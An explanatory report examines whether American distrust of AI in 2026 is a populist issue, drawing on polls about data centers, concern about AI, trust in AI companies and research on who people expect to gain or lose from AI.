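# Public distrust of AI as a populist issue, and whether "greater good" arguments provoke backlash

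## What does it mean to call distrust of AI a populist issue?

Many Americans distrust artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 that distrust became an election issue. Much of the argument concerned data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in September 2026, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The hostility crosses party lines. Around the same time, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist who once advised Donald Trump, gave the keynote speeches at a Washington conference that demanded a stop to AI. Both attacked the corporate oligarchs behind it, as Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, put it in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism*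 (2026). By December the phrase "AI populism" had reached French political writing. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, Puel (2026) warned that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use it to dominate everyone else.

### Populism and AI populism

Scholars usually start from the definition of populism that the political scientist Cas Mudde gave in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004): an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. In a later lecture, Mudde called this ideology "thin-centred" because on its own it tells us little about the kind of world populists want. They take the rest from a host ideology, often some form of socialism on the left and nativism (putting the native-born first) on the right, which is how Sanders and Bannon can both be populists. A rival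 definition, described in the University of Oslo's guide to the concept, treats populism as a strategy by which an individual leader wins power through direct support from unorganised followers. This definition fits the AI case badly because the opposition has no such leader.

In Mudde's account, populists separate the people from the elite on moral grounds, so wealth alone doesn't make someone part of the elite; many populist leaders are rich. They also treat only the people's side as legitimate. Mudde contrasts this with pluralism, the view that society contains many groups with legitimate interests who must compromise. A homeowner who expects a data center to raise her electricity bill, and who wants the company to cover the difference, is still a pluralist. She becomes a populist when she decides that the company and the officials who let it in are corrupt and working against people like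 her. A cheque from the company that might have satisfied her before could then look like a bribe.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley culture, applied the idea to AI in her April 2026 essay *AI populism's warning shots*. She defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as more than a normal technology and sees it as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold this view think that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it on an unwilling public to cut jobs and surveil the population. Sun calls these supposed aims "sinister", so the view fits Mudde's moral account of populism. She adds that AI populists consider AI's usefulness as a tool "immaterial" compared with the social change that comes with it.

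This helps explain a puzzle that Sun had raised two months earlier in *my week with the AI populists*, a report from Washington: how can people use AI every day and also tell pollsters that they hate it? An office worker might save half an hour each morning by drafting her emails with ChatGPT, and she would miss it if it were gone. She might also believe that its makers mean to sell her employer a version that does her whole job, and not remember anyone asking her whether that was a good idea. These views are consistent, because she can value the tool's help with her own work while objecting to what the makers' project means for who will run things in ten years. Giving up the half hour would do nothing to stop that project. Sun made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, saying that people will admit a chatbot speeds up their emails,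 but that this is too small a benefit from something that might take their job or kill them.

### Four attitudes that get one name

"Anti-AI" can mean at least four different things. A person may distrust the technology because she thinks it makes things up or nobody can control it. She may distrust the companies, expecting them to lie or keep the gains for themselves. She may oppose a particular policy or building. She may also care enough about any of these to let it decide her vote.

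People often hold one of these attitudes without the others. A safety researcher can fear the technology and still trust the firm he works for. Residents filmed at public meetings in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complained of noise, falling property values and the drain on energy and water, all of which could be said of a building that had nothing to do with AI. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman lists fear, products that AI has made worse, data centers, and dislike of the tech billionaires as sources of hostility. A poll that measures only whether people feel positive or negative about AI combines all of these.

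Sometimes, though, people oppose data centers because they distrust AI. Sun's friends in the industry complain that halting data centers just moves the construction to other countries. She thinks they are probably right but have missed the point. Most people know nobody who works at an AI company and have no way to influence what it builds, so they "grasp at whatever leverage they can get". A zoning hearing may be the only place where a resident who distrusts OpenAI has any influence. Opposition to a data center is therefore weak evidence about whether people distrust AI, unless someone also asks them why they oppose it.

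The fourth attitude is salience, or how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. Salience can be low even when opinion is lopsided, and measurements of it depend heavily on how pollsters ask. In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and people could evidently choose several. EconoTimes reported that 35% chose AI and 85% chose the economy. When Gallup asked registered voters to rate data-center construction as an issue, 30% called it extremely important. Both questions presented the issue to respondents. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), a July survey by the Pew Research Center, instead asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. The economy led with 29%,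 and fewer than 4% named AI.

So AI was a real concern but seldom the main one. In April, Sun claimed that AI was rising in salience among US voters faster than any other issue, but a month later she told Bankless, in *AI populism warning shots before 2028*, that AI populism was not yet a primary force in American politics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI would be the top issue of the 2028 presidential election, but conceded that it was missing even from Gallup's running list of the country's most important problems. The issue might suit populists because it lets a politician attack both parties at once. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, more than on any of the other eleven issues. The next highest figure was 33%, for the budget deficit.

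### Who pays, and who decides

Complaints about unfairness come in two kinds, and data centers prompt both. The first concerns distributive fairness, or whether people accept how the costs and benefits are divided. Loudoun County in Virginia has roughly one data center for every two square miles. When Sun toured the county for her Washington report, she found data centers looming over backyards and schools, a constant mechanical hiss, felled trees and power lines across the roads. Defenders pointed her to construction jobs and an immense contribution to the local tax base. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the costs and benefits fall on different people. Forecasts have Virginia's household electricity rates rising by up to 25% by 2030, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026). A family three counties away could pay that higher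 rate and receive none of Loudoun's tax revenue.

Procedural fairness means that the people affected had a real say in the decision. Residents may feel cheated by a project with generous terms if they learn of it after the council has agreed to it, yet defend a mediocre deal that they voted for. The New Republic asks for both kinds of fairness when it says that companies should accept regulation even at a financial cost and that communities should get "real democratic input" on data centers.

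It is often hard for an outsider to tell which kind is at work. In Indianapolis, councilman Ron Gibson backed a data center in his district and told a planning meeting that it would bring 300 jobs over three years. Sun writes that the audience kept booing. (In April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at Gibson's home and left a note against data centers.) Perhaps the crowd thought 300 jobs were too few, doubted the number, or thought Gibson had made up his mind before the meeting. Each objection calls for a different remedy.

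### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

This report examines two claims. The unfairness claim is that people oppose AI at least partly because they believe a few gain while others lose. The greater-good claim is that leaders make this opposition worse when they defend AI by its total benefit to a nation or to humanity, without saying who gains and who loses. Promises to cure disease are a common form of this greater-good framing.

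People who call AI unfair will surely oppose it more, but this correlation is the weakest evidence for the unfairness claim, because people who already dislike AI are likely to call it unfair too. Better evidence would show that the belief still predicts opposition among people who expect the same personal gain or loss and see the same dangers. Stronger evidence still would be a case where support changes when the benefits are divided differently but their total stays the same. If support didn't change, or if fear of losing control of the technology explained the opposition just as well, the claim would be doubtful.

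The closest rival to the populist explanation is plain self-interest. Sun quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people's attitudes to technology depend on what it does to their incomes. A weaver who loses his living to a power loom will fight the loom whether or not he has a view on how society should share the proceeds. But self-interest doesn't fully explain a Pew finding that Krugman cites, in which Americans expect AI to be bad for society by a wide margin and bad for themselves by a smaller one. Many people are evidently considering more than their own incomes. They may be concerned about fairness, but they could as easily be reacting to cheating in schools or a stream of alarming news.

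The greater-good claim needs a stricter test, and the usual one is a survey experiment. Researchers recruit, say, two thousand people and randomly assign half to read a paragraph on how AI will make the whole country richer. The other half read a neutral text or nothing, and then everyone answers the same question about a data center. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. This method isolates causes well, but it isn't realistic. People answer a minute after reading one paragraph, which is different from voting and even more different from hearing the same promise for five years. Sun reports that people now ask where the cancer cure is. If resentment builds over years of such promises, a single paragraph may not reproduce it.

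Such an experiment can detect backfire, which occurs when a message moves its audience in the opposite direction to the one intended. Backlash is organised or electoral opposition that tries to stop or reverse a technology or policy. Either can happen without the other. Voters may remove a council over their electricity bills even if no speech changed anyone's mind. A speech may also move its readers two points away from its position on a survey scale without having any political consequences.

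A message can also look as if it backfired when it only failed to persuade. The jobs promise booed in Indianapolis may have angered people, had no effect, or even won over a few who kept quiet. Only a comparison with people who never heard the promise can separate these possibilities. For the same reason, an experiment that compares a greater-good message with one that spells out who gets what can show which works better, but it cannot show backfire unless a third group reads neither. Evidence that people who read the greater-good message ended up more opposed than that third group would support the claim that such arguments provoke backlash, while finding them equally or slightly less opposed would weaken it.

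### Is it about AI at all?

Some critics think "AI populism" is a new name for something old. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites (the English craftsmen who broke machines in the early nineteenth century), made this case in *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026). *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, from the newsletter precariatmusings, quotes his reply to Sun. Merchant thinks most people see AI as extending an already unequal system and speeding up the inequality, rather than forming a new worldview about a plot by billionaires, so the right word is "just, 'populism'". The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had earlier made a similar point, quoted in *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism".

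Sun concedes much of this herself. She told 80,000 Hours that AI populists see AI as an extension of a broader worry about a small corporate elite, and she described a "preexisting populist backlash" against billionaires and tech companies. It is still disputed whether beliefs about AI add anything to that older distrust. If they don't, safer models and better products will do little to calm people who are really angry about who runs the economy, and opposition to AI will rise and fall with the general mood. A settlement specific to AI could work if those beliefs do add something.

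Researchers could describe the same data center to some people as the property of a tech giant and to others as the property of a public university. This would separate distrust of elites from distrust of the technology, but it would not settle the argument between Sun and Merchant, since both expect the tech giant to get less support. To test their disagreement, researchers would have to keep the owner the same and change the technology. They could tell some people that a tech giant plans to build an AI data center, and others that it plans to build a warehouse with the same noise, power use and number of jobs. Equal opposition to the two would favour Merchant's view. Greater opposition to the data center would mean that AI itself adds to the opposition, though a follow-up question would have to establish whether people were suspicious of an elite project or simply afraid of the technology.

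Existing surveys could also help. Political scientists have questionnaires that measure populist attitudes in individuals, as the University of Oslo's guide notes, and they find such attitudes even among people who don't vote for populist parties. If people's general scores predicted their opposition to AI so well that asking about AI companies barely improved the prediction, Merchant would again be right. The strongest evidence would come from surveying the same people over several years. If Merchant is right, most opponents of AI in 2026 should be people who already distrusted elites before chatbots arrived. He would find it hard to explain a large group of opponents who had trusted elites before then.

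Comparisons between countries tell us less. Precariatmusings notes that people in China are considerably more cheerful about AI, even though China also has a youth unemployment problem, and attributes this to trust in an elite that has raised living standards since 1979. This fits the account that traces distrust of AI to older distrust. But China and the United States also differ in what people can safely say about their rulers' projects, and no survey of attitudes to AI can control for that difference.

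## How many people distrust AI, and who are they?

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has changed little since 2023. The longest record comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked adults six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The percentages below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the sample sizes come from its reports on each survey.

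| Survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | More concerned, under-30s only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 9% | 55% |

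Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change of wording can't explain it, because the only one recorded in the full results from Pew Research Center (2026) came after 2021, when Pew stopped asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began asking about AI. Since 2023 the total has stayed within two points, about the margin of error in the latest survey.

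Although the total stayed flat, age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance because it continued through three surveys in a row. In 2024, people aged 65 and over were 20 points more likely than the under-30s to be mainly concerned, but by 2026 the gap had narrowed to four points.

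### What the polls measure

The size of the concerned group depends partly on which answers a pollster offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, chosen because they recruit people at random, and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in June, while only 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, with no middle answer, and 34% said good while 55% said harm. The positive share was almost four times as large as Pew's, and the negative share was about the same. The two questions differ in other ways too, but many Americans who call themselves ambivalent seem to lean towards optimism when they have to choose.

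Opinion looks still more evenly divided in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that polls for Democrats. In it, 44% of Americans call themselves optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic. Yet 69% think AI would be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans. These results are compatible, because someone who expects better chatbots but doubts that superhuman machines will ever arrive could answer "optimistic" to the first question and "harmful" to the second. In the deck's closing summary, Blue Rose leaves out the condition about superhuman intelligence and reports that nearly seven in ten believe "AI's rise" will be mostly harmful, which makes the public seem much gloomier than the poll found.

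Sampling also affects the results. Blue Rose found adults under 35 to be the most optimistic age group, by 47% to 36%, whereas Pew found the young increasingly worried. The questions differed and Blue Rose polled several months earlier, but it also used online panels. Roser left out all polls from panels that anyone can join, citing one in which a fifth of young American adults called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. If anyone could join Blue Rose's panels, Pew is the better guide to the young. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) had warned in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. At that point they considered the evidence mixed on whether people were more positive or negative about AI.

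Attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a February and March survey of 1,330 US citizens. Only 17% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next ten years, and 42% expected it to be bad. But 57% expected it to help medical research, a much higher share than for any other field. By comparison, 24% thought it would make government more effective and 19% thought it would help the economy.

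This exception matters for the greater-good claim because leaders often defend AI by promising cures. Even if everyone who was hopeful about the country was also hopeful about medicine, about four in ten Americans must have expected medical benefits without expecting AI to be good for the country on balance. So when such promises fail to persuade people, disbelief can't be the whole reason.

### Companies, government and the parties

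More Americans distrust the companies and government officials who make and regulate AI than feel mainly concerned about the technology. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. They were less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively.

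The leaders of AI companies fare worse. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, and 45% had none at all. Some people who aren't especially worried about AI evidently still don't trust the people who run it. When the same poll asked which was more worrying, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. These answers are what we would expect if the grievance were with an elite, but a cautious person with no populist leanings might say the same about a young industry with few rules.

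Americans view some technology companies much more favourably than others. Blue Rose Research found that 78% had a favourable opinion of Google and 19% an unfavourable one. For OpenAI the figures were 29% and 36%, and most of the rest hadn't heard enough to say. Yet only 27% trusted tech companies even somewhat to do the right thing in developing AI, so many people must like Google without trusting tech companies to develop AI. This is evidence against Merchant's view that hostility to AI is just the old hostility to corporate power, but it is weak evidence, because people may be rating Google as users of its maps and search engine.

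Majorities in both parties are wary of AI, but the parties have begun to separate. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Gottfried and colleagues found that the figures were 61% and 74%. The simplest explanation is that people trust a government run by their own side. This explains less well why views of AI companies also split, since the companies didn't change hands. Republicans and Democrats distrusted them about equally in 2024, at 60% and 59%, but by 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. The national figure for companies was 59% both times. Perhaps Democrats had come to see the companies as Trump's allies, though Pew's figures don't show whether this is so.

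Democrats and Republicans still differ only slightly in their general concern about AI. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned, and only about one in ten in each party were mainly excited. The gap widens when pollsters ask about the speed of AI development or the severity of its risks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious.

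AI is still not very partisan compared with other issues. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than he had. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI regulation was large, at 65 points, but it was the smallest of the eight. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. This gives populists an opening, which will narrow if partisans keep moving apart.

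### The young and the frequent users

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 members of Generation Z, aged 14 to 29, in February and March. It found that 31% said AI makes them angry, up nine points in a year. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful from 27% to 18%, while the share who felt anxious stayed at about four in ten. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 83% of the adults and 74% of the schoolchildren thought AI built to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder.

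Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that the anger may come from AI worsening the prospects of entry-level workers. Pew's figures fit this fairly well. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. It also rose among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, but that older group's general concern about AI fell by nine points over the same period. Expecting AI to destroy jobs evidently doesn't alarm everyone equally. It may most worry people still looking for a first job, and if so, self-interest explains part of the generational shift.

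Young people who use AI often are much less likely to be angry about it. Gallup found that 18% of daily users were angry, compared with 59% of those who never use it. Using AI may make people like it more, but people who dislike AI also avoid it, and comparing users with non-users can't separate the two effects. The amount of use barely changed over the year, and daily users were no angrier than before, so most of the increase in anger must have come from people who use AI less. However, the share of daily users who felt excited about AI fell by 18 points, to 44%.

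Chatbot use among adults has risen sharply, with no sign that this has reduced concern about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Over roughly the same period, the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI went from 51% to 52%. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Users may value that help and still object to the larger AI project.

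Some people may also have little choice about using AI. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and that figure includes anyone who does so because a manager expects it. Rising use is therefore poor evidence that the public has come to trust AI.

### Insiders and everyone else

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, compares the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts to many of the same questions. Pew surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024 and found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know more about the technology, but most of them also earn their living from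 it, and either could explain their optimism. However, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%, which makes it difficult to dismiss distrust of the companies as ignorance.

A similar gap separates British employers from the public. Opinium polled 2,000 British adults and 506 employers in April 2026 for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Among employers, 48% thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it destroyed, compared with 17% of the public. Some insiders seem unaware of the gap. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several leading AI labs were surprised when reporters told them about the negative polls. One founder of an AI email company replied, "We don't really see that."

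### Other countries

Britons' views of AI are much like Americans'. In the King's College London survey, 24% thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. Almost half would rather avoid it, though more expected to use it in future than expected not to. Fewer women (18%) than men (30%) thought it was positive for humanity. In June, 41% of adults told the Office for National Statistics (2026) they thought AI could do no good in their own lives. Most Britons dislike AI companies, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

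Opinion is generally milder outside the United States. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report responses to Pew's question in 25 countries. The median shares were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited. The United States was among the most worried countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where roughly half were mainly concerned. The mainly excited were well short of a majority in every country. Israel had the largest share, at 29%, followed by South Korea and Sweden at 22% (Gondola 2025, citing Pew). In most of these countries, then, people who are less worried are mainly ambivalent. Other surveys find optimism in some places. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more positive than Americans or Britons. Axios cites Stanford data showing that the share of people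 worldwide who expected more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited by it, probably because enthusiasts pay more attention to AI in the first place. In South Korea, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Familiarity doesn't explain the differences between countries or the changes over time. It would predict more enthusiasm in the United States than in India, since about half of Americans had heard a lot about AI and only 14% of Indians had, according to a summary in The Living Library. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points.

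Trust in government may be a better explanation. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 55% of people across the countries Pew surveyed had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI. In the United States a year later, 67% had little or no confidence that their government could regulate it effectively. The two questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the earlier explanation that Chinese optimism comes from trust in the elite. If this is right, Americans are unusually worried partly because they don't expect anyone to keep the companies in check.

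## Do people oppose AI because they think its costs and benefits are shared unfairly?

Americans and Canadians generally expect companies to gain from AI and workers to lose, and researchers have measured this expectation well. But people oppose AI because of unfairness only if they also object to this division and the objection makes them more opposed to AI. Researchers have much less evidence on whether either is true.

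Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners" and that they judge by the last 20 years of technology. Blue Rose Research found similar doubts when it asked how the rise of AI would affect different parts of life. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 49 points for the number of jobs in the US and by 17 points for the cost of living, but by only 9 points for the US economy. Many people must therefore expect AI to cut jobs without expecting it to damage the economy, which makes sense if they think the gains will go to people other than workers.

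Blue Rose presents these worries as part of a populist moment. When it asked 6,260 people in December 2025 to choose between two descriptions of the country, 64% said America is "rigged for the elite", with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules, and 26% said things are mostly fair and people who work hard can get ahead. In another survey a month later, 69% agreed that a small group of private tech companies should not be left to decide how AI is developed and used, which is unsurprising when only 27% trust such companies to do the right thing. Blue Rose doesn't state who paid for this research. The slides carry the name of America Is All In, a coalition that campaigns for climate action, and Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, hosts them. The involvement of these groups probably explains why so many of the questions concern energy and pollution, but it gives no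 particular reason to doubt the "rigged" figure.

A bigger weakness is that the "rigged" question doesn't mention AI, and Blue Rose doesn't show that people who call the country rigged are the ones who fear AI. Its figures suggest that the link is weak. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris, 88% chose "rigged", compared with 41% of Trump voters. Yet the two groups had nearly the same expectations of AI. On American jobs, negative answers led by 53 points among Harris voters and by 45 among Trump voters. If seeing the country as rigged made people much gloomier about AI, their expectations should have differed more. But Trump voters may have had other reasons for gloom that hid the effect, or they may have called the system fair only because Trump was running it.

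A general dislike of tech companies doesn't fit the results either. Blue Rose found that 76% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Amazon, almost as many as liked Google. The "rigged" question went to a different sample two weeks earlier, but if both samples represent the country, at least 40% of Americans must both like Amazon and believe that big corporations play by their own rules.

### Four theories of who gains

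The most detailed evidence on who people expect to gain or lose from AI comes from Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They surveyed 6,056 people through YouGov in November 2023, half in the United States and half in Canada. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company that used generative AI, and answered eight questions about the effects they expected. Four were about the company's profits, demand for its products, and the products' quality and price. The other four were about whether AI would make workers better at their jobs or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring and inequality within an occupation.

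The researchers sorted people into types with latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups from patterns in their answers. Someone who expects wages to fall, for example, may also be more likely to expect prices to rise. The method assumes that answers are related in this way only because the population is a mixture of types, and that within any one type the answers are unrelated.

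Suppose that 40% of people belong to a gloomy type, in which 80% expect lower wages and 70% expect higher prices. The rest belong to a cheerful type, in which the figures are 20% and 30%. Multiplying the probabilities within each type shows that 56% of gloomy people and 6% of cheerful people expect both, which is 26% of everyone. Only about 20% would expect both if the two answers were unrelated across the whole population. The computer works backwards from such surpluses to find the type sizes and answer probabilities that best reproduce the combinations of eight answers people gave. It then estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type.

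The researchers still have to decide how many types to use. Borwein and colleagues chose four, partly because each additional type improved the fit less than the last, and they named the types themselves.

| Type | Share | What they expect from AI | Policies, compared with the other types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, workers lose jobs and pay, and customers pay more for worse products | More support for taxing and regulating AI and for cutting immigration |
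| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers' skills, product quality and profits improve, but prices rise and hiring falls | More support for education, retraining and, surprisingly, trade restrictions |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Less support than Complementers for trade restrictions |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little changes for anyone | Least support for most policies, though not for cutting immigration |

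Each person could choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall, so the types disagreed mainly about the other policies. In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020. In Canada, Substituters were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with union roots. Similar beliefs about AI were therefore associated with voting for the right in the United States and the left in Canada, as we would expect from Mudde's account of populism.

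Beliefs about ChatGPT can't have caused these votes, because both elections took place before OpenAI released it. The party people supported may have shaped their beliefs about AI, or something older, such as where they lived or what work they did, may have shaped both their choice of party and their beliefs about AI.

The Substituters, who are the largest group, hold almost exactly the belief described in the unfairness claim. But the survey recorded what they expected, not whether they thought it was fair. A Substituter might want to tax AI because she resents the company's profits, or because she thinks the tax would save her job. The Complementers also expect higher prices and less hiring, yet they favour helping workers adapt over holding AI back, so expecting some people to lose is evidently not enough to make someone hostile to AI.

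The survey is also three years old, and the partisan pattern has changed since. In 2023 the people who saw AI as a threat to workers leaned Republican, but by June 2026 Pew found Democrats slightly more concerned about AI than Republicans. Borwein and colleagues suggest that Trump's alliance with the big AI firms may have reshaped his voters' attitudes, at least for a time. If so, party loyalty can outweigh people's beliefs about who gains from AI. In June, *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) announced a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

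### Cheaper phones and fewer jobs

As part of the same survey, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment that varied who gained and who lost (*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, American Journal of Political Science). People read short scenarios whose details varied at random and said how far they supported each one. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could compare support for scenarios with and without a large price cut and attribute the difference to the price cut.

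Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that the study used 81 scenarios and that each person read about either AI or offshoring (moving work abroad). Each person judged four scenarios. Magistro and her co-authors gave examples in an essay for Foreign Affairs. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25% of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25%. In another, prices and factory jobs stayed the same while customer service jobs fell by 25%.

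Changes in price affected support for AI at least as much as changes in employment did. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reports that support fell when a scenario tied AI to job losses, and that it fell more among Republicans than Democrats. But people who hear that AI will destroy jobs also seem to consider how it will affect them as customers, and the Substituters expect higher prices and worse products.

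People who oppose AI over its costs may be partly right about prices. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that its contribution has been rising. That is small compared with US inflation after the pandemic, but it conflicts with the usual promise that AI will make things cheaper.

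The experiment doesn't quite test the unfairness claim, because its scenarios changed the total benefit as well as how it was divided. Someone who likes the scenario in which smartphone prices halve might care about fairness, but she might equally be thinking about the country's total gain or the price of her own next phone. A cleaner test would keep a company's savings from AI at, say, $100 million and vary only whether shareholders, customers or workers received the money.

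Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, although both groups read scenarios with the same kinds of price and job changes. They can't have been judging only by how many jobs disappeared and how much prices fell. Perhaps they objected to offshoring giving work to foreigners, which would still be a complaint about who benefits. If so, people may tolerate more from an AI company they see as one of their own than from one they see as an outsider.

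Respondents also rated possible government responses on a scale from one to five. In the essay, retraining averaged 4, immigration restrictions 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. Northeastern University reports that retraining came first regardless of party, but in the essay Republicans rated immigration restrictions at 4.0, higher than retraining. If these answers came from resentment of AI companies, we might expect Republicans to put regulating the companies first. Many of them instead preferred to restrict immigration, although immigrants had nothing to do with the decision to adopt AI.

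### Politicians and their constituents

Local politicians in Canada are more optimistic about AI than the people they represent. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 of these politicians with 5,510 of their constituents, again using latent class analysis. The politicians most often thought AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to think it would replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the make-up of the two groups.

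A constituent could reasonably conclude from this that her council doesn't see AI as she does. A populist would add that the politicians are optimistic because they expect to share in the gains. The study contains some evidence for a more innocent explanation, which is that politicians' views depend on how automation has affected their area. Those in places hit hard by earlier automation were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits, even though they held the same kind of office as their colleagues elsewhere.

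### Fairness, fear and older distrust

Someone who tells a pollster that AI will enrich companies and hurt workers may be afraid for her own job, or she may feel secure but worry about everyone else. She may think the split is unfair, even if nobody ends up poorer. Or she may have distrusted big business for decades and be giving the answer that fits. In all four cases she would seem to think AI's costs and benefits are shared unfairly, but only the third is a judgement about fairness.

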